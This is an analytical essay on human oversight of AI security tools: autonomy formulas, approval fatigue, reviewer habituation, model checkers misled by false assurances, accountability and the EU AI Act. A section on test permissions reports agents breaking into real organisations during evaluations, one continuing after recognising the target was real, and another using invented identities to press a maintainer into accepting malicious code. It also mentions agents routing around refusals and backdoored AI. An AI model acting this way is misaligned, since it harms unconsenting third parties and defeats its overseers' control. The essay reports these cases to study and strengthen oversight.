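Nobody has measured the weights, and the paper gives no values for them or method for estimating them. Yet they can determine whether the tool acts alone. Suppose a tool scores 0.6 for explanation, 0.9 for performance and 0.4 for uncertainty. With equal weights, trust is (0.6 + 0.9 + (1 − 0.4))/3 = 0.7. Suppose also that disconnecting the shop's server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, autonomy is 0.775, which is Level 3 in the paper, and the tool disconnects the server by itself. If both are 1, autonomy is 0.55, which is Level 2, and the tool has to ask first.

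The formulas can also give values outside the permitted range. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, a highly complex and risky task with an untrusted tool has an autonomy of −1. A perfectly trusted tool gets full autonomy however risky the task is, which contradicts the paper's advice to keep critical decisions under human oversight. Good explanations can make up for poor performance, even though people sometimes believe a wrong answer because the tool explains it well. The formulas also omit urgency and whether an action can be reversed. They are better used as a list of things to consider than as a way to calculate autonomy.

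The framework's evidence comes from simulated attacks on a port, in which about ten defenders worked with a language-model assistant. Mohsin and colleagues report that the average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes and the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. They don't report results for a similar team without the assistant, and the defenders may have improved with practice. The exercises also didn't test whether the formulas give the right level.

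### Must human involvement fall as autonomy rises?

In this framework, the formula defines human involvement so that it falls as autonomy rises. That is reasonable if involvement means the share of actions that a person approves, but not if it means hours of work, which can rise with autonomy.

Suppose a tool proposes 100 actions a day and an analyst spends five minutes approving each, which takes just over eight hours. The SOC then lets the tool act without prior approval. Analysts now spend nine hours auditing 20 of the actions, at 15 minutes each, and undoing six mistakes, at 40 minutes each.

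*Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade et al., 2025) lists 29 core functions of a SOC and proposes a thirtieth, configuring and supervising AI agents, which it expects to become a larger part of the work. The proposal shows why an organisation shouldn't assume that greater autonomy will free its analysts, though it doesn't measure how much work the new function would involve.

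A single number for autonomy also hides differences between the steps of a task. The university's Companion, for example, had a lot of autonomy in gathering evidence and none in acting on it.

### Switching between arrangements

The level of autonomy can also vary by case. CSIRO researchers proposed a scheme called A²C (automate, augment and collaborate). As Mohsin and colleagues describe it, the tool handles routine alerts alone, offers suggestions on harder ones, and explores complex threats with an analyst. They say a prototype reduced the number of missed attacks while analysts kept control of unfamiliar cases.

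Varying the level of automation by alert could save more time than using a fixed level, but something has to decide which cases are routine. If the tool passes on only the cases it is unsure about, it will still handle cases where it is confidently wrong. Attackers would try to make intrusions look routine so that analysts don't see them. A SOC using this scheme should therefore also send analysts a random sample of the cases the tool handled alone.

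### When does approval become nominal?

If a tool sends an analyst 200 requests a day and each takes five minutes to judge, she needs nearly 17 hours to judge them all. If she has two hours, she can spend 36 seconds on each and will probably approve most without checking. The SOC's policy still requires a person to authorise every action, but in practice the tool is making the decisions.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes the same point about agents in banks and suggests looking at how quickly reviewers respond and how often they edit or reject a proposal. An analyst who takes three seconds to approve disconnecting a server almost certainly hasn't checked whether it is running a backup.

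The most detailed recent figures on approval come from code review, not SOCs. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The data cover 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
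| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also left fewer comments on the code, averaging 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload are the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would still have inspected it as closely as before. That isn't convincing, because checking a more reliable tool less can be sensible, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Even the later reviews ended in approval less than half the time, so most reviewers weren't approving everything.

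People approve inappropriate actions in experiments too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated agent that attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants whose approval was required for every action let through about 40% of those seven. They had no professional software background and nothing real to lose, so security analysts may do better.

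Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) about using agents in their own work said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, the agent had been free to act without asking, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a routine-looking installation script doesn't show what the script will do. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

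Refusing a request may not stop an agent either, because many agents then look for another way to reach the same goal. If an analyst won't let a tool disconnect the shop's server, the tool might try to block all of the server's traffic at the firewall, with the same result. The analyst needs to be able to refuse the outcome as well as the command.

### Fewer and graver requests

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks certain dangerous actions, always allows certain low-risk ones, and asks a person about the rest. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do.

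Suppose 188 of the 200 daily requests concern ordinary laptops, accounts and outside addresses, and 12 concern servers. If the tool handles the 188 by itself, the analyst can spend 15 minutes on each of the other 12, or three hours in total. Auditing 19 of the automatic actions at five minutes each would take about another hour and a half.

Tools can also combine requests for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on a group of related actions or on a whole plan. An analyst could give one approval for a plan to isolate three laptops and reset their owners' passwords. This works best if the plan names the laptops, because permission to "contain the infection" could cover many other actions.

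Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Yan's experiment, a second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They received about 11 approval requests each instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 inappropriate actions that went ahead. Yan compared the designs only as a whole, so the experiment can't show why the second group was more permissive. Perhaps setting the rules gave people a false sense of security.

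*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simulation in which each approval request makes approval of the next one more likely. Under one policy, the system asked for approval only for payment amounts and new payees. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the policy allowed without asking. The 31% is only illustrative because the amount of fatigue is assumed. Still, the result suggests that SOCs should choose which actions need approval by the harm a mistake could do, not by how many interruptions they would avoid.

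The wording of a request may also matter. A message that gives only a server's technical name and a command is hard to judge at two in the morning. A better message would say that the action will close the shop, that an analyst can reverse it in ten minutes, and that the evidence is one unusual transfer. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether an action is reversible, but this recommendation is based on interviews and still needs testing.

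### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An analyst can record her own verdict before she sees the tool's, which makes it harder for her to accept the tool's answer without thinking. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this approach reduced over-reliance. Those experiments weren't about security, so the size of the benefit for analysts is unknown.

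Having the analyst judge requests independently of the tool saves little time, because she has to do the full investigation herself. If each investigation takes 15 minutes, judging all 200 requests this way would take 50 hours. It makes more sense for the 12 requests about servers, or for a random sample of routine ones. It also shows how often the analyst and the tool disagree when neither has influenced the other, which approval records can't show.

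Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't fully protect analysts from bad advice, since they can still change a correct answer, as some participants did in Tariq and colleagues' experiment. A SOC could ask for a written reason whenever an analyst changes her verdict, though she might then keep a wrong answer to avoid the extra work.

### Asking a second person

For a very costly action, a SOC can require two people to agree. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong "not malicious" verdicts. If two analysts each had a 46% chance of accepting a wrong proposal, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it about 21% of the time:

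0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.21

But the second analyst may assume the first one checked. If she agrees with 90% of the wrong proposals that reach her, the pair will accept 41% of all wrong proposals, hardly better than one person. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the two judgements separate. The second analyst should see the original evidence and give her answer before she learns what her colleague decided.

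Two-person approval at least doubles the review work and can lengthen the delay, so it is a poor choice for responding to a fast attack. It also makes every action harder to authorise, including justified ones. If each analyst would approve 90% of justified requests, two independent analysts would both approve only 81%.

Yu and colleagues suggest two less demanding measures, neither of which they tested. Teams could rotate reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of an agent's work, and ask a second person to inspect long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Rotation might keep people alert, but it could also remove the reviewer who knows the system best.

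### Planting test cases

A SOC can test whether analysts catch bad requests by adding some that are deliberately wrong. For example, the tool might request to disconnect the shop's server because of a transfer that the calendar lists as a planned backup. If the analyst approves the request, the system blocks the action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests to detect whether reviewers have stopped paying attention.

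These tests can reveal careless approval that approval rates can't, because even a careful analyst approves most requests when the tool is usually right. If an analyst also approves the planted requests, the review adds little.

A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often an analyst approves bad requests. If she rejects 20 planted requests out of 20, her true error rate on such requests could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The test cases also need to resemble the tool's real mistakes, because absurd requests are easy to reject. If planted cases are frequent, analysts may start to reject good requests or treat every strange alert as a test. Telling analysts that tests exist, but not when they will come, would be fairer than testing them in secret and might keep them more alert.

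### Using a second model as a checker

A second model can check every request without fatigue, but this helps only if it examines the evidence instead of accepting the first tool's output. Liu and Gao studied a closely related problem in October 2026 by testing how language models treat the output of a *static-analysis tool*, which examines code without running it.

Researchers gave the models pairs of C and C++ functions, one with a vulnerability and one in which developers had fixed it. The researchers' own analyser added notes about the code. Some notes were true, some falsely described a missing safety check as present, and others falsely described a real check as missing. The study covered 916 pairs and 11 model set-ups from four companies.

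False assurances did more harm than false warnings. One DeepSeek model identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. The worst-affected models lost 19 percentage points. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. The DeepSeek model classified 67% of the fixed functions correctly with true notes and 79% with false warnings, apparently because the warning led it to look for the check and find it.

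The same model disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to check each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for the false warnings. So it could usually detect a false assurance, but often didn't check for one unless asked.

They then tried to make the models more careful. Wording the assurances as claims to verify raised the DeepSeek model's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On new functions the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. They first asked the model to compare each claim with the code, then, in a second request, listed the claims that had failed and asked for a verdict. In a preplanned test on 300 new pairs, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%. An Alibaba model's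 rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been chance.

The separate step doubles the number of requests, and it can also reject true warnings. When asked to check individual claims, the DeepSeek model rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings. Some of these may have been harmless in context, but a project that automatically discarded every rejected warning could miss real vulnerabilities.

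The study used single functions and invented notes, and it didn't include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It also tested models that rely on an analysis tool, not models that review each other's security decisions. Still, its main result resembles Bono's finding that wrong "not malicious" verdicts clearly misled analysts while wrong "malicious" ones had no clear effect. If a model that checks security decisions is misled by false reassurance as easily as people are, it may miss the same attacks.

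A SOC can reduce this risk by giving the second model the original evidence but not the first tool's verdict. If the first tool has concluded that the shop's server is only running a backup, the SOC should ask the second model to check whether that is what the server is doing. The model can then search the calendar for a planned backup, look up who owns the unfamiliar address, and pass the case to an analyst if it finds neither.

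## Who is responsible for what an automated security tool does?

A tool can't be held accountable for its actions, so the people and organisations that build it, set its limits and deploy it are responsible for what it does. An analyst who approves an action shares that responsibility only as far as she could have judged the action and stopped it. Responsibility is a separate issue from whether people catch a tool's mistakes, because even a tool that was never wrong could lack the authority to enter someone's system, publish a flaw, read private messages or shut down a service.

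If a tool correctly detects a vulnerability in a hospital's server, the tool's owner still needs the hospital's permission to break in and prove it.

Two codes of conduct cover this kind of authority. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes ethics guidance for people who respond to attacks. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is for researchers who study computers and networks. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harms and weighing them against benefits), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Both codes are written for people, but someone who sends an agent to do the work keeps the same duties.

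### Permission to test

A company that hires someone to attack its systems normally agrees in writing on which systems are in scope. An AI agent needs the same limits, enforced by something other than its own judgement. Between April and July 2026, agents undergoing security tests reached people and organisations that had not agreed to take part.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic reviewed the runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The prompts told the Claude models that they had no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. The prompts also set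 no limits on where the models could look.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs that affected this company, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but that didn't make it stop. An internal research model did stop once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

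An agent's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation may help explain its behaviour, but it doesn't mean the system's owner consented. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic told them three days after identifying the incidents, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That seems right, because Anthropic chose the tests, wrote the prompts and ran the models without their usual safeguards. But Irregular could also have checked the connection, and Anthropic's statement doesn't settle how the two companies would divide the blame.

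In the other case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

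AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant. A count of damaged systems would leave out the maintainer, who was lied to, had to deal with the result, and had not agreed to serve as a safeguard in a government test. Under the *Menlo Report*, researchers should seek people's consent or justify going without it, and should consider people whom the research affects indirectly.

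AISI had opened the connection so that the agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It says it was previously unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. It also admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. AISI made these decisions, so it is responsible for them, even though nobody there chose the agent's targets. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

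Both accounts come from the organisations that ran the tests. Each says it is working with METR, an independent evaluator, on an outside review.

Criminal law may not settle who is responsible when an agent leaves its test environment. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, the basic offence requires a person to know that the access is unauthorised. An engineer may not know this if she doesn't realise the agent has left the test environment. She may still have been careless, and her employer may still owe the victims an explanation and help with repairs.

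### When to disclose a flaw

Publishing a flaw early can help attackers, but waiting leaves users exposed to anyone else who has found it. Under FIRST's guidance, responders should agree on a timetable with the maker and others affected, and give users enough information to protect themselves. Anthropic, for example, normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details.

A tool that automatically publishes every flaw on day 90 can publish too early or too late. Suppose the maker of a medical records system releases a fix on day 85, and hospitals need two more weeks to install it. Publishing on day 90 would help attackers reach the hospitals that haven't finished. But if attackers had started using the flaw on day 20, waiting until day 90 would be worse than publishing sooner. A tool can count the unpatched servers and look for signs of attack, but someone still has to decide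 whose risk matters more. The hospitals should be heard in that decision because they would bear the risk.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act takes part of this decision away from manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to meet these deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
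| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available |

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they aren't public disclosures. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. A vulnerability that nobody has exploited doesn't trigger the reporting deadline, so the duty to report wouldn't apply to most of the AI findings that maintainers now receive.

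The regulation doesn't define when a manufacturer becomes aware. If a tool detects an attack on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday, the manufacturer might argue that the 24 hours began on Monday. A regulator could reasonably reject this, since it would reward companies for leaving alerts unread. The tool could send the early warning itself, but it would then report false alarms to the authorities as attacks. Giving one person on call the authority to send the warning would probably work better.

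### Reading employees' messages

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees believes that one of them is leaking designs. A tool reads everyone's private messages and identifies the culprit without accusing anyone else. Its false-positive rate is zero, but that rate can't measure the harm of reading 999 innocent people's messages.

An analyst checking the tool's work could make the intrusion on privacy worse, because she would have to read some of the messages too. The important decision comes earlier, when the company chooses what to collect. FIRST's guidance includes duties of confidentiality and responsible collection. The company could first check who had opened the design files, then look more closely at those few people.

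In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages and dismissed him for using a work account privately, which the company had banned. The court ruled for him because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the company had warned him that it might read the messages themselves, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method. Nobody disputed that the messages were his, so more accurate monitoring software wouldn't have helped the employer.

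### Containment that harms other people

The previous section's rule for automatic containment was to act when the probability of an attack exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the cost of acting by mistake and L is the loss avoided by acting immediately. If a company's mistakes harm other people but it counts only its own costs in C, it sets the threshold too low and acts too readily.

Suppose a hosting company's server runs 40 small online shops. Disconnecting it by mistake would cost the host $10,000 in refunds and the shops $90,000 in sales. In a real attack, disconnecting it immediately would save the host $50,000.

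Counting only the host's costs: 10,000 / (10,000 + 50,000) ≈ 17%

Counting the shops' costs too: 100,000 / (100,000 + 50,000) ≈ 67%

If the tool is 40% confident, it should act under the first calculation and wait under the second. But containment can also benefit outsiders. After an attacker took over a server at the supercomputing centre in 2021, the server scanned at least 250 machines elsewhere. If disconnecting the host's server also saved outsiders $150,000, the threshold for acting would fall to 33%, so the tool should act.

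Even a correct total doesn't give the host the right to impose the loss. The shops may have agreed in their contracts to let the host disconnect them in an emergency, but others, such as patients who can't reach a clinic on the same server, may have agreed to nothing. The *Menlo Report*'s principle of justice concerns who bears the burdens and who gets the benefits. The host can prepare by moving urgent services to a separate server or deciding in advance whom it will compensate.

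An organisation's authority also ends at its own systems. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) lists as a possible advantage of AI that it could respond to an attack before anyone has identified the attacker. If the response is a counterattack, it could easily harm someone innocent. A victim who had retaliated against the machine scanning it in 2021 would have damaged a research centre that was a victim itself.

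### Is it a mistake to trust such a tool?

Taddeo and colleagues' main argument is about who stays in control. They define *trust* as delegating a task with no control, or almost none, over how the other party performs it. *Reliance* allows some control, including the ability to stop the task. They argue that people should rely on AI for cybersecurity but not trust it, for these reasons:

1. Trust is justified only if one can estimate how likely the other party is to behave as expected, and the risk if it doesn't.
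2. People normally base that estimate on past behaviour.
3. An attacker may have tampered with an AI system so that it behaves normally until a particular input appears. Its good record would then say little about what it will do next.
4. Testing can't rule this out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.
5. So nobody can properly assess whether the system deserves trust, and whoever uses it should keep control.

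They recommend that suppliers develop the system in-house, using data they have checked themselves, and train it against simulated attacks. Suppliers should also keep a copy in a controlled setting, monitor the working system continuously, and raise an alert when its behaviour differs from the copy's.

These controls suit the systems of 2019 better than today's. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* used commercial cloud services, so they couldn't insist on in-house development. A copy made after an attacker had tampered with the system would contain the same tampering. A language model can also give two different answers to the same question, so some differences from the copy would not be signs of tampering. Taddeo and colleagues accept that smaller companies may not be able to afford all three controls, but want all three used for national security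 and defence.

The argument against trust also depends on how trust is defined. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it without stopping to question it. On this view, people can trust objects. A climber trusts her rope when she puts her weight on it without wondering whether it will hold, even if she inspected it that morning. An analyst could likewise trust a tool's address lookups during a night shift while her employer audits them every month. Trust and control are then compatible, because they can occur at different times or involve different people.

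Other philosophers, following Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), hold that trust, unlike reliance, can be betrayed. The owner of a shelf that collapses may be disappointed, but she hasn't been betrayed. If these philosophers are right, an analyst can't trust a tool, though she can trust the people who made it.

Part of the disagreement is about words, since Taddeo and colleagues still want people to delegate tasks to AI, and Nguyen's account doesn't imply that unquestioning reliance is always wise. They differ more over whether coherent trust requires giving up control. An organisation can't pass its responsibility to the tool under any of these accounts. Taddeo's *On the Risks of Trusting Artificial Intelligence* (2021) addresses how to rely on AI where it is useful but trust isn't justified.

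### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also try to pass its responsibility to the analyst. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can end up with most of the blame when it fails. Elish names this after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because blaming the person protects the system's reputation.

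One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the filters where the accident began. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish objects that blaming them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

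In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's own emergency braking didn't work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video, so she shared some of the blame. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

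Rules can also shift blame onto the human operator without any bad intent. Elish notes that an aircraft's autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the autopilot has officially worked correctly. A security tool that requests approval creates a similar record. If an analyst has 200 requests to review and 36 seconds for each, and she approves a disastrous shutdown, the log will show the request and her approval.

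Sometimes the technology is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The machine indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, and the manufacturer's software was blamed. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation. The technicians also couldn't have known that the machine had failed. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the news breaks immediately and they appear to have had a chance to intervene.

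If the deception in AISI's case had worked, the project's history would have shown the maintainer approving malicious code, and the first people to report the incident might well have asked why the maintainer hadn't checked it. The decision to give the agent open internet access would have taken longer to come out.

Elish writes about public blame, mainly in the United States, not about how courts assign liability. Her argument also doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. An analyst who had an hour to examine a request but approved it without reading it can't fairly blame the tool.

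### Can required oversight make things worse?

Many governments deal with the risks of automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, so the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor blame the overseer when the system goes wrong.

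For example, a city might want a tool that cuts off a resident's access to its online services when the tool detects signs of fraud. If officials worry about mistakes, the vendor can promise that an employee will approve each decision. That promise may persuade them to accept a tool they might otherwise have rejected, even if nobody has tested whether employees notice the mistakes.

Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review its case. This makes the people who choose the system responsible for justifying it before it has harmed anyone.

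Green's evidence concerns government decisions about people, such as benefits and criminal justice, so it applies only partly to security. Some reviewers of security tools do catch errors. Curl's maintainers rejected most of the vulnerabilities that an AI scanner reported, and a maintainer stopped the malicious code in AISI's test. A SOC also can't hold a public consultation on every detection rule. But it can follow the first part of his proposal and count its analysts' approval as a safeguard only after measuring whether they catch planted mistakes.

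### What does a reviewer need?

Elish and Green both suggest that signing off on an action isn't enough to make someone answerable for it. Suppose an analyst receives a request at 2 a.m. to disconnect the server that runs an online shop. She can fairly answer for her decision if she has enough time, information and power to make it.

A person who reviews an automated security tool's requests needs time to examine each one. Before an accident, her manager can compare her workload with the time a proper check takes, as easily as an investigator can afterwards. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

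An analyst asked to approve a tool's action has to see the original evidence as well as the tool's summary. She should also know how often the tool is wrong about servers, what will stop working if she agrees, and whether she can reverse the action. The operators at Three Mile Island had many alarms but lacked the one reading they needed.

**Power** means that she can refuse, undo the action or stop the tool, and that she won't suffer for using her judgement. If her manager questions every refusal but never an approval, she has little freedom to refuse. She may also need to wake someone with wider authority, since an expert in attacks isn't necessarily entitled to close a shop.

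An analyst's share of the responsibility should depend on whether she had what she needed to judge the tool's action. If she had the evidence but only 36 seconds to review it, most of the responsibility for a careless approval belongs to whoever set her workload. If she had everything she needed and ignored a clear warning, much of it is hers, though her employer is still answerable to the affected customers. A SOC can make responsibility easier to establish by recording what the analyst saw, how long she had, and who decided what the tool could do.

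### What does the EU's AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives human overseers several of these powers, but only for systems that the Act classes as *high-risk*. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, with some exceptions.

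Making analysts aware of automation bias is a weak remedy because the bias comes partly from workload. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn an analyst about relying too much on a tool, but her employer decides how many alerts she gets. Article 26 does require the organisation using a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, though "support" might include it.

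None of these duties applies yet. The Act can classify AI as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, or under Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the Annex III deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq. The Annex I deadline is 2 August 2028, according to Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines*.

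Many security tools will probably never come under Article 14. The European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on the high-risk category exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the critical-infrastructure category, even when it protects a power station, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The exclusion is based on a distinction between cybersecurity components and safety components. That distinction may be hard to defend for a tool that can disconnect equipment by itself, because a mistaken shutdown could endanger people.

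A security tool inside a regulated product may fall under the product route. Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) notes that the draft specifically names cybersecurity systems as potentially covered. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can count as a safety component under this route simply because its failure would endanger people or property. An AI system that guards a medical device against intruders might qualify if a false alarm could stop the device during treatment. The product must also be of a kind that needs a safety assessment by an outside body.

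Tools that monitor staff may count as high-risk under the employment category, which covers AI meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this category broadly, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. A provider can normally claim an exemption if its system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But the draft would deny the procedural exemption to a system that scores or ranks its input, and the preparatory one to a system that recommends a decision on a particular case. No exemption applies if the system *profiles* people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or behaviour.

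In the draft's example, a customs tool that assesses the risk of goods isn't profiling because it doesn't evaluate a person. By the same reasoning, a tool that scores a server for signs of attack probably doesn't profile anyone, but one that scores how likely each employee is to steal does. If the second tool counts as high-risk, Article 26 will also require the employer to tell workers about it before using it.

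The same rules could affect the use of AI to check the reviewers. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI system looks for unusual decisions by recruiters and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process, which the Commission treats as profiling. If a SOC used AI to score how carelessly its analysts approve a security tool's requests, the scoring system might therefore be high-risk even if the security tool was not.

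## When is trust in an AI security tool justified?

An organisation has good reason to trust a security tool with a task if the tool does that task reliably in tests on the organisation's own cases, and if analysts can easily check a result they doubt. A tool with high average accuracy can still be wrong about the few serious alerts among thousands of routine ones. Reliability against rare attacks is also hard to prove, because even a tool that catches all 300 attacks in a test might miss one in 100 in actual use.

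### Calibrated trust

The main terms come from research on older automation, such as autopilots and alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call over-reliance *misuse* and under-reliance *disuse*. They say false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that false alarms often occur because whoever set the alarm's sensitivity ignored how rare the danger was.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) attributes both mistakes partly to trust that doesn't match what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the machine's capabilities.

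Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. An analyst can therefore trust a tool and still check its work, which Taddeo and colleagues' definition of trust would rule out. She might also follow a tool she distrusts because she has no time to do anything else.

Trust that matches a tool's average reliability can still be wrong for a particular task. Lee and See also want trust to have *resolution*, meaning it rises and falls with the tool's capability, and *specificity*, meaning it concerns a particular function or moment. If a tool explains commands correctly 99% of the time but traces only 60% of attacks to their source, an analyst should trust it more to explain commands than to trace attacks. If half of the log data stops arriving one night, she should trust the tool less until the data returns.

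Hiring sceptical people may not help. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, but say this needs more research.

### Is the tool's own confidence accurate?

Many tools attach a probability to each result. A tool is calibrated if these probabilities match how often its results are correct. The tool's calibration is separate from whether the analyst's trust is calibrated.

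Suppose a tool marks 100 findings as 90% certain and reviewers confirm 60 of them. The tool is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The *Brier score* measures such errors as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a real finding and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. Each of the 60 real findings adds 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the 40 false ones adds 0.9² = 0.81:

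(60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33

If the tool had marked every finding as 60% certain, the score would be:

(60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24

The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 30-point error. But a tool that gives every finding the same 60% is not much use, because an analyst still can't tell which 60 are real. A tool that separates likely findings from unlikely ones scores better:

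| Confidence the tool gives | Real findings | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 100 | 60 | 0.33 |
| 60% for all 100 | 60 | 0.24 |
| 90% for 50, 30% for the other 50 | 45 and 15 | 0.15 |

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a standard way to split the score into these parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

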